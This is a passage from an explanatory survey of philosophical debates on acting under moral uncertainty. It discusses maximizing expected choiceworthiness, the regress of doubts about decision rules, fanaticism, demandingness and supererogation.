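Podgorski (2020), in *Normative uncertainty and the dependence problem*, raised a related difficulty for the Excluders. In the example, an honest angel with a perfect understanding of good and bad leaves a boxed gift with Heloise, an ethics professor, and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. She can tell from a squeal inside that the box holds one of two rare creatures, an azzip or a buzzip. She is evenly split between two theories of value.

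| Opening the box releases | Value on Theory A | Value on Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| An azzip | +1 | −2 |
| A buzzip | −2 | +1 |

Heloise should obviously open the box. If Theory A is true, the angel must have brought an azzip, and if Theory B is true, a buzzip, so opening the box is certain to be worth +1. But if Theory A is true and an Excluder applies it to her 50% credence in each creature, the expected value of opening the box is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, so she ought to leave it shut.

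The case also causes trouble for MEC. If Heloise uses the same 50% credences to work out what opening the box is worth on each theory, she gets −0.5 both times, so the average is also −0.5. Podgorski therefore criticizes existing views on both sides. The remedy is to work out each theory's figure assuming that theory is true, which gives +1 on both. Podgorski argues that only people who count moral uncertainty can use this remedy. MacAskill and Ord don't run into the problem because they limit their examples to choices without factual uncertainty.

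Robinson thinks the Excluders can solve the problem simply by having Heloise ignore the creatures. She knows that the angel, an honest expert, has said the result will be good, and this is a fact about the angel. In the same way, a person can accept a pie from a friend who nearly always brings good ones, without working out which pie it is. Robinson then constructs harder cases and argues that the Excluders can handle them too, though they must redefine some terms. One change is to count any doubt as moral if it results from uncertainty about a fundamental moral fact.

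Even so, Tarsney considers Podgorski's objection "all but decisive", and presents it without the angel. In this version, a person knows that an option will have one outcome if the first theory is true and another if the second is, and that it will be good either way. Nobody has vouched for the option, so it's less clear what an Excluder could use in place of the angel's word, although the person must have learned somehow that the outcome depends on which theory is true.

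### Does the same hold for self-interest?

Weatherson also argues from prudence. Bob could stop at an art gallery on his way home. He knows that the art is beautiful and that he won't enjoy it. He would lose nothing by going, and he thinks it possible, though unlikely, that appreciating beauty is good for a person whether or not he enjoys it. Dominance implies that he should go. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by walking straight home, and concludes that there is no norm for uncertainty about one's own good, and so none for moral uncertainty either.

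MacAskill and Ord accept that either both hold or neither does, but they think the example is a poor one because Bob could spend the time in the gallery on something he enjoys. They replace it with a choice between two equally long routes home, one of which passes great buildings he hasn't seen before, and they think he should take that one. Someone who sided with Weatherson about the gallery might well say that either route is fine, so this version probably won't change many minds.

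More is at stake in their other examples. Charlie is fairly confident that only pleasure is good for him, but gives some credence to the view that friendship and achievement are good in themselves. He could plug into a machine that would make his life feel slightly more pleasant but leave it without friendship or achievement. MacAskill and Ord think plugging in would be too risky, even if pleasure is in fact all that matters.

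Rebecca is evenly split between the view that a good life is a pleasant one and the view that it is one of self-realization. She can choose a decadent life, a life of secluded study, or a mixed life with nearly all the pleasure of the first and nearly all the self-realization of the second, losing only one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. She should clearly choose the mixed life. But many people believe that pleasure and self-realization both matter, and on their view the mixed life is the best one. Readers may therefore be confident about Rebecca's choice partly because they share that belief, and not only because they find hedging appealing.

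### What the chooser cares about

The parity argument omits a difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. In expected utility theory, as economists and philosophers usually understand it, the values represent how strongly the chooser prefers some outcomes to others, so a person who doesn't care about money makes no mistake by turning down a good bet. In MEC, the values come from moral theories, and the chooser may not care about them at all. So the authority of expected utility theory in ordinary choices doesn't automatically carry over to MEC.

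MacAskill and colleagues apply ordinary decision theory to the preferences of a morally conscientious person. If someone cares about morality only somewhat, moral uncertainty affects what it is rational for her to do only to that extent. If she doesn't care at all, they can still criticize her for taking a grave moral risk, because a conscientious person with her credences wouldn't take it. They draw a comparison with Kant's shopkeeper, who acts as an honest person would by giving correct change, though purely out of self-interest.

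This answers the objection about people who don't care, but it doesn't establish MEC. Under MEC, a wrong ten times as serious must count exactly ten times as much. Someone could fit MacAskill and colleagues' description of conscientiousness and yet mind it twenty times as much. She would still mind serious wrongs more than slight ones, and she could maximize the expected satisfaction of her own preferences while departing from MEC.

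### Doubting the rule itself

If people should take account of their doubts about utilitarianism, it seems they should also take account of their doubts about MEC. Someone might have 80% credence in MEC and 20% in My Favorite Theory. To act on those credences, she would need a rule for choosing between rules. She could doubt that rule too, and so on without end.

MacAskill and Ord don't answer this objection in their paper. They set aside uncertainty about decision theory and rationality, and refer readers to MacAskill's 2017 article *Smokers, Psychos, and Decision-Theoretic Uncertainty*. The reply came in the first chapter of the 2020 book.

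There, MacAskill and colleagues argue that the regress may never start. Even if someone can have doubts at any given level, it doesn't follow that anyone can have doubts at every level at once, just as any runner might win a race but they can't all win. Human minds are also limited, and most people would struggle even to understand what it means to be uncertain about how to deal with uncertainty about how to deal with moral uncertainty.

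They then describe a series of theories. T1 is a moral theory, T2 is a rule for people who are uncertain about T1, T3 is a rule for people who are uncertain about T2, and so on. A person follows the first theory in the series that she isn't uncertain about. She always gets an answer as long as there is such a theory, and she doesn't count as uncertain about any theory she has never thought about.

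The ladder applies to people whether or not they believe in it. MacAskill and colleagues call this "strict liability", a term they borrow from John Broome, and argue that no view can avoid it. Even the principle that people should handle moral uncertainty however they see fit applies to people who reject that principle.

MacAskill and Ord admit in a footnote that, as Tarsney pointed out to them, nobody on the ladder can act on a theory without being fully certain of it. This is a serious problem for MEC, which belongs on the second rung. A philosopher who has studied its rivals and is 95% confident in MEC can't follow it and has to go up to T3, while someone who has never heard of the rivals can follow it straight away. They also concede in the footnote that a person with doubts at every level would get no answer.

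### Ways to stop the regress

Tarsney restates the problem so that appealing to human limits can't solve it. Tarsney considers a reasoner who makes no logical errors and thinks without effort, but who isn't certain which moral theories or rules of choice are true. For any option and at any level, she should have at least a little credence in some rule that forbids the option, and she can't settle her doubts at one level without going up to the next. So if a rule applies only to those who accept it, she is never permitted to do anything. Since this is absurd, Tarsney concludes that at least one rule applies to people whatever they believe about it. Tarsney thinks that if this is true of a perfect reasoner, it is also true of the rest of us, because we are trying to choose as she would.

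Sepielli has suggested a different way to avoid the regress, by distinguishing conscious doubt from the kind a person has about anything she wouldn't bet her life on. A guitarist isn't certain enough of what a guitar's strings are to bet her life on it, but she can play a chord without thinking about them. Similarly, a person can act on a rule she isn't consciously doubting. Sepielli concedes that this explains only how people manage to act, not why doing so isn't reckless.

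The doubts might also stop mattering. Trammell (2021) proved that under certain conditions, the verdicts at successive levels converge. The person must have credence in only finitely many rules at each level. Each of these rules must score all her options on a shared scale and place an option's score strictly between the highest and lowest scores from the level below. Suppose an option is worth 0 on one moral theory and 100 on another. The rules at the next level might score it 30 and 60, and those above them 40 and 50, so the disagreement keeps shrinking.

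But the gap can keep shrinking without ever closing. Tarsney notes that, without further assumptions, convergence is guaranteed only at "transfinite" levels, which come after the whole infinite series of ordinary ones. The conditions also exclude MEC's main competitors. MFT takes an option's score from the favorite theory alone, without any compromise between theories, and MFO doesn't seem to provide scores of the right kind. The result therefore doesn't apply to people with any credence in either, who probably include most of those who have read the debate.

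Tarsney's own solution is to exempt one rule from doubt, the enkratic principle. In its usual form, the principle requires a person who believes she ought to do something to do it. Tarsney extends it to cases of uncertainty, using MEC as the working version. He stops the regress here because, on his view, practical rationality consists in responding well to one's beliefs about one's reasons. Michael's belief about what he owes to distant strangers is such a belief, but a belief that MFT is the correct rule of rational choice isn't. So his moral doubts affect what it is rational for him to do, while his doubts about MEC don't.

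Weatherson draws the opposite lesson from the regress. If some standard has to apply to people regardless of what they believe, it could just as well be the true moral theory. Tarsney's main answer is Podgorski's case, in which a person held to the true theory must turn down an option she knows to be better. How well this answer works depends on whether Robinson's defense of the Excluders can be extended to the version without an angel.

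Stopping the regress this way also doesn't show that MEC in particular is the right rule. Tarsney uses MEC only as a familiar example, and leans toward a rule based on stochastic dominance. On that rule, an option is irrational only if some alternative is at least as likely to reach every level of choice-worthiness and more likely to reach at least one. Tarsney expects this rule to agree with MEC surprisingly often in practice, and to work better in some of the cases that cause problems for expected values.

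## Fanaticism, demandingness and optional good deeds

Expected values cause the most trouble when the stakes are enormous on a theory that someone thinks is almost certainly false. Under MEC, that theory can still settle what she should do. Philosophers call this the problem of fanaticism, and Ross was the first to raise it for moral uncertainty.

### Doug's lie

In MacAskill and Ord's example, Doug can save ten people by telling a lie that mildly harms someone else. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which saving the ten is worth 10 and the lie costs 0.1, so lying scores +9.9. He has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences. The most natural way to put that into numbers is to score lying at minus infinity. Not lying scores 0 on both theories. The expected choice-worthiness of lying is then

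0.99 × 9.9 + 0.01 × (−∞) = −∞

so under MEC Doug should let the ten people die. It makes no difference if his credence in absolutism is one in a trillion, or if the lie would save a million people, because any positive fraction of an infinite loss is still infinite. Yet it seems obvious that he should lie.

Ross suggested either accepting the result, however counterintuitive, or faulting Doug for his credences, since a reasonable person would give such a theory zero credence or an infinitesimal one (above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number).

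MacAskill and Ord reject assigning either zero or infinitesimal credence to absolutism. On the standard understanding, someone with zero credence in absolutism is certain that no evidence could change her mind. But it is easy to imagine such evidence, such as everyone else in the world accepting absolutism after long reflection, or God announcing that it is true. Infinitesimal credences don't fit standard probability theory, and they seem overconfident given that Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe, on some readings, were absolutists.

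Accepting MEC's result doesn't solve the problem, because MEC may not produce one. A real Doug would also have some credence in a theory on which it is absolutely wrong to let the ten die. More generally, for any option, people will have some credence in a theory on which it is infinitely wrong and some in a theory on which it is infinitely right. MacAskill and Ord say this problem "simply breaks MEC". The sum of plus infinity and minus infinity is undefined, so no option has an expected choice-worthiness and MEC can't favor any option over another, even when Michael is deciding what to do with his £20.

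### Three ways to defend the rule

MacAskill and Ord mainly reply that uncertainty about facts leads to the same problem. Nobody should give zero credence to an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers, or to a future science that produces infinite amounts of good. They admit that decision theorists have found no wholly satisfactory solution, but they think the best solution for factual uncertainty will also be the best for moral uncertainty. Since their primary claim is that people should treat the two kinds of uncertainty alike, they set the problem aside.

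This protects the parity claim but makes it less useful. The argument for MEC relies on the authority of expected utility theory. If that theory breaks down whenever someone takes infinite stakes seriously, then parity leaves us with a rule for moral decisions that still needs repair.

The other two replies concern absolutism itself. The first is that absolutism may only rank options, in which case there is no fact about how much worse lying is than letting people die. Doug can then use the Borda rule, and he should lie. But with two options, the Borda rule picks the one favored by the theories with the greater total credence. So as long as Doug's credence in absolutism is below 50%, he should also lie for a trivial benefit that makes lying only slightly better according to utilitarianism.

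MacAskill and Ord don't treat every theory with strict prohibitions this way. On some theories, killing one person is permissible if it saves enough others, say 10,000. Killing is then as bad as saving 10,000 lives is good, and MEC can use that figure. Under MEC, a person with 1% credence in this theory and 99% in utilitarianism should kill one to save others only if she would save at least 101, because the badness of killing, weighted by her credences, is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 100.99 lives. Many people would find that caution reasonable.

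The last reply is that Doug may be unsure how to put his two theories on a common scale. The infinite result assumes that saving a life has the same value on both theories. Instead, a lie could be equally bad on both. Lying would still be infinitely more important than saving lives on absolutism, but only because saving lives would have almost no value on that theory and would only break ties between options that involve the same number of lies.

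MacAskill and Ord score options with pairs of numbers to represent both possibilities. The second number matters only when the first numbers are equal. Telling the truth scores zero in both places on every theory, so the choice depends only on the scores for lying.

| Theory | Score for lying |
|---|---|
| Absolutism, with 1% credence | (−1, 10) |
| Utilitarianism, if it agrees with absolutism about lives | (0, 9.9) |
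| Utilitarianism, if it agrees with absolutism about lies | (99, 0) |

On absolutism, the lie counts as −1 in the first position and the ten lives count as +10 in the second. If a life has the same value on both theories, the utilitarian score of 9.9 also belongs in the second position. If a lie is equally bad on both theories, the 0.1 that utilitarianism subtracts for a lie must equal 1 in the first position. All utilitarian values are then multiplied by ten, so 9.9 becomes 99 in the first position.

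Let q be Doug's credence in this second scaling of utilitarianism. The first number for lying averages 99q − 0.01. MEC favors lying when this average is positive, which only requires q to be above 0.01/99, or about one in 10,000.

Most people want this answer, but a tiny credence still produces it. The version of utilitarianism in which Doug has nearly 99% credence adds nothing to the first number, so it affects the choice only if there is an exact tie. A smaller benefit can reverse the result. Suppose the lie produces a good worth only 0.2, for a net gain of 0.1 on utilitarianism. On the second scaling that gain becomes 1, and Doug should lie only if he has at least 1% credence in that scaling. If he has 0.5%, he should refuse to lie, although he is 99% sure that lying is better.

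### Whether solutions for facts work for morality

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, challenges the main reply by arguing that the known remedies don't simply carry over to moral uncertainty. The problem also arises without infinities. In Nick Bostrom's story "Pascal's Mugging", a mugger promises an astronomical amount of value in return for a wallet. If the victim gives him any credence at all, a large enough promise makes handing over the wallet the option with the higher expected value. A moral theory can create the same problem, as in this example.

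| Option | Moderate theory (99.999%) | Fanatical theory (0.001%) | Expected choice-worthiness | Expected value after capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 10 | 9.97 |
| B | 5 | 1,000,000 | 15 | 5 |

Under MEC, a person should choose B even though she is 99.999% sure that A is better. The last column is for a remedy discussed below.

Some decision theorists hold that a rational person's values have upper and lower limits, so no mugger could promise enough. But in MEC the values come from moral theories, and some of these have no limit. On total utilitarianism, an extra happy life adds just as much value no matter how many there already are. Even if a person puts most of her credence in a theory with a limit, any credence left in an unlimited one could still determine her decision.

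This objection also applies outside moral uncertainty. A total utilitarian who is certain of her theory and unsure only about facts can't put limits on value either without giving up that theory. MacAskill and Ord themselves warn that such limits would make choices depend oddly on facts about the past and lead to bizarre recommendations near them.

Another remedy is to be cautious about risk. Buchak's theory reduces the weight of unlikely gains, but unless that weight falls to zero, high enough stakes can make up for the reduction. Under the squared rule described earlier, a person would choose A in Baker's example, but she would choose B if the million became a trillion. Ignoring small probabilities altogether causes a different problem, because a lottery with a tiny chance of doom and a near certainty of winning a penny would count as a sure gain.

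A person could also convert choice-worthiness into a quantity that levels off as it rises, and maximize the average of that. Baker uses a curve that levels off at 100 and −100. The million then counts as only 100, and A wins by 9.97 to 5, as the table's last column shows. But the curve also shrinks differences in stakes that ought to matter. Suppose one option is worth 100,000 on a theory with 49% credence and 0 on a theory with 51% credence, while another is worth 0 on the first theory and 10,000 on the second. The curve converts both large numbers to about 100, so the second option wins by 51 to 49. My Favorite Theory gives the same kind of verdict, which MacAskill and Ord found reckless.

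People can also doubt whether such caution is correct. As the stakes on the fanatical theory grow, B's score grows without limit under MEC but hardly changes under the cautious rule. Someone who weighed the two rules by their stakes would therefore follow MEC, and fanaticism would return in the choice between rules. Baker suggests that defenders could deny that doubts about decision theory affect what a person should do. This resembles Tarsney's way of stopping the regress, but it doesn't answer the objection about hidden stakes.

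On a third approach, people may ignore any possibility they know to be false, even if they aren't certain it is false. Bostrom's victim can keep his wallet because he knows the mugger is a fraud. Baker replies that nobody knows absolutism is false in the way the victim knows this. People also don't know that a familiar theory is true at its usual scale rather than in a version on which everything matters a million times more, because the usual arguments for the theory don't favor either version. Gustafsson noted this about utilitarianism.

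Baker adds an argument about borderline cases. Suppose multiplying a theory's stakes by k is just enough to make it fanatical. Someone who rejects the version at k would probably have rejected the version just below k for the same reason, and there the reason would have been mistaken. So her belief that the version at k is false is too unreliable to be knowledge. This argument works only near the boundary, so people may still be able to know that the most extreme versions, which do the most damage, are false.

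Finally, a person could try to avoid fanaticism by applying variance normalization to all her theories. Baker imagines someone evenly split between Singer's demanding view of aid and Dudeism, a religion that is modeled on a character in *The Big Lebowski* and mainly teaches people to take it easy. It seems she should put far more of her time and money into helping others than into bowling and drinking White Russians, but normalization gives Dudeism as much influence on her choices as Singer's view. This doesn't count against normalizing theories that can't be compared. But using normalization to avoid fanaticism removes the sensitivity to stakes that was the reason for preferring MEC to its rivals.

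Baker undermines the expectation that a solution for facts will also work for moral decisions, but doesn't refute the claim that people should use the same decision theory for both. Someone could apply the rule about knowledge to both, for instance, and find that she knows less about morality, so the rule might still let an extreme moral theory determine her decisions.

Baker concludes that fanaticism makes MEC less plausible than its rivals, such as My Favorite Theory and the moral parliament. But someone who follows My Favorite Theory and favors total utilitarianism can still be vulnerable to Pascal's mugging. Rules that avoid fanaticism between theories also tend to neglect stakes. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) proved in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* that choosing the option with the highest credence-weighted median is never fanatical on their definition. However,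 if someone has 51% credence in one theory and 49% in another, an option's median is always its score on the first theory, no matter how seriously wrong the option is on the second.

Ross's advice to accept the result therefore still has some appeal where the stakes are finite and the averages exist. Kaczmarek and Lloyd (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, cite a dilemma from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas: anyone who rejects fanaticism must either let people pass up an arbitrarily large possible gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk, or deny that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. Baker points out that accepting fanaticism would make comparing high-stakes theories a top priority, and that the search for ever larger infinities would lead philosophers into comparative religion and mysticism.

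### Is the rule too demanding?

Small credences also matter in a more everyday objection, which Barry and Tomlin make at length in *Moral uncertainty and permissibility* (2016). Singer argued that failing to give much of one's income to the very poor is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. Most people who hear the argument reject it, but they should give its conclusion some credence. Giving seems certain to be permissible, since everyone agrees that it is at least that, and keeping the money might be seriously wrong. Dominance therefore implies that people should give. Critics conclude that Dominance, and therefore MEC, is too demanding.

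MacAskill and Ord accuse the critics of double counting. If a moral view's demands are a reason to doubt it, people should already have lowered their credence in Singer's view, and they shouldn't count that reason again when choosing a rule for acting under moral uncertainty. Similarly, nobody could refute MEC by insisting that eating meat isn't wrong.

That reply doesn't help with the Dominance argument, which requires only a credence above zero. A person could lower her credence in Singer's view from 20% to 0.1% and the verdict would be the same. So the demands wouldn't count twice, because they wouldn't affect her decision at all.

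MacAskill and Ord's second, stronger reply is that choice-worthiness includes all of a person's reasons, including her reasons to spend money on herself, her family and her friends. If Singer is wrong, giving may be slightly worse than keeping the money, so dominance no longer applies. Whether she should give then depends on her credence in Singer's view and on the stakes.

MacAskill and Ord estimate the stakes using about $3,400, the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate at the time of the cost of doing as much good as saving a child's life. By common-sense morality, a person in a rich country must pay that much to save a drowning child. They think this would still be true if the money removed only a one in ten chance of the child drowning. If a one in ten chance of saving a life is worth the sacrifice, saving a life for certain is worth at least ten times the sacrifice. They find the intuition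 much shakier at one in a hundred, so the stakes may be less than 100 times as high on Singer's view.

If the stakes are r times as high when Singer's view is true as when it is false, giving has the higher expected choice-worthiness at any credence in his view above 1/(1 + r). That threshold is about 9% when r is 10 and about 1% when r is 100, close to the paper's rounded figures of 10% and 1%. If doing the same good cost twice as much, the lower estimate of r would fall from 10 to 5, and the threshold would rise to about 17%. MacAskill and Ord admit that the calculation is very rough, but it does show that people can't get from moral uncertainty to a duty to give without first deciding how plausible Singer's view is.

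### Good deeds beyond duty

This solution conflicts with the common-sense view that giving $3,400 to the poor is supererogatory (good but beyond what duty requires), not a small mistake. Sung (2023), in *Supererogation, Suberogation, and Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, objects that counting all of a person's reasons makes supererogatory acts impermissible and makes some suberogatory acts (bad but permissible) obligatory.

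MacAskill and Ord consider three accounts of supererogation and think MEC can accommodate them all.

- An act is supererogatory if it is among the most choice-worthy options and is also praiseworthy. Praise doesn't change how choice-worthy anything is, so MEC is unaffected.
- Two options tie for most choice-worthy overall, and the supererogatory one does more for other people. MEC needs only the overall scores.
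- The supererogatory option is the most choice-worthy, but not by enough to make it obligatory. MEC already takes account of how much better one option is than another.

A view that is harder to accommodate is that a person can have more reason to do one thing than another even though both are permissible. MacAskill and Ord find this difficult to understand unless it reduces to one of the three accounts. They advise anyone who holds it to score the better option higher, and perhaps to develop a separate theory of what is permissible under uncertainty, which the paper doesn't attempt.

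Kaczmarek and Lloyd think this leaves out something important. In their example, a person can stop a runaway trolley from killing five strangers by putting her legs in its path. She is confident that the sacrifice is optional, but has some credence in a view that requires it. Under MEC, she may choose either option only if both have exactly the same expected choice-worthiness. Otherwise MEC either requires the sacrifice or forbids it, however confident she is that it is optional.

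MacAskill and Ord propose splitting choice-worthiness into two quantities. A reason's requiring strength counts toward making an option obligatory, and its justifying strength counts toward making the option permissible. A person's right over her own body might strongly justify keeping her legs without requiring it at all. Under this proposal, an option is appropriate if its expected justifying strength is at least as great as the expected requiring strength of every alternative.

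In the example, saving the five has a justifying and a requiring strength of 5 on both views. Refusing has a justifying strength of 10 on the common-sense view and 0.5 on the demanding one. If she gives the two views equal credence, refusing has an average justifying strength of 5.25. This exceeds the requiring strength of saving the five, so she may refuse. She may also save the five, because refusing has a requiring strength of only 0.5. If there were eight people on the track, saving them would have a strength of 8 and she would have to do it. With five, she may refuse as long as her credence in the common-sense view is at least about 47%.

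This rule gives the same verdicts as MEC when the two strengths never differ, so it extends MEC more than it replaces it. It also changes the advice about charity. Someone choosing between a $500 television and a donation may buy the television if her reasons to please herself have enough justifying strength, although donating remains the better act. Horton and Ross (2025), in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, instead allow for optional good deeds by letting people choose whatever maximizes expected utility relative to some permissible set of preferences.

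Kaczmarek and Lloyd accept that their rule is as fanatical as MEC. It can also be fanatical about permissions. Suppose a person is certain that her requiring reasons count strongly against an act, and 99.9% sure that nothing justifies it. She gives the remaining 0.1% of her credence to a theory on which the act has a justifying strength of 100,000, so its expected justifying strength is 100. If the alternative has a requiring strength of only 10, the act is appropriate under the rule. Kaczmarek and Lloyd reply that the rule still ranks the act as much worse than the alternative, and that avoiding this verdict might lead to implausible verdicts in other cases.
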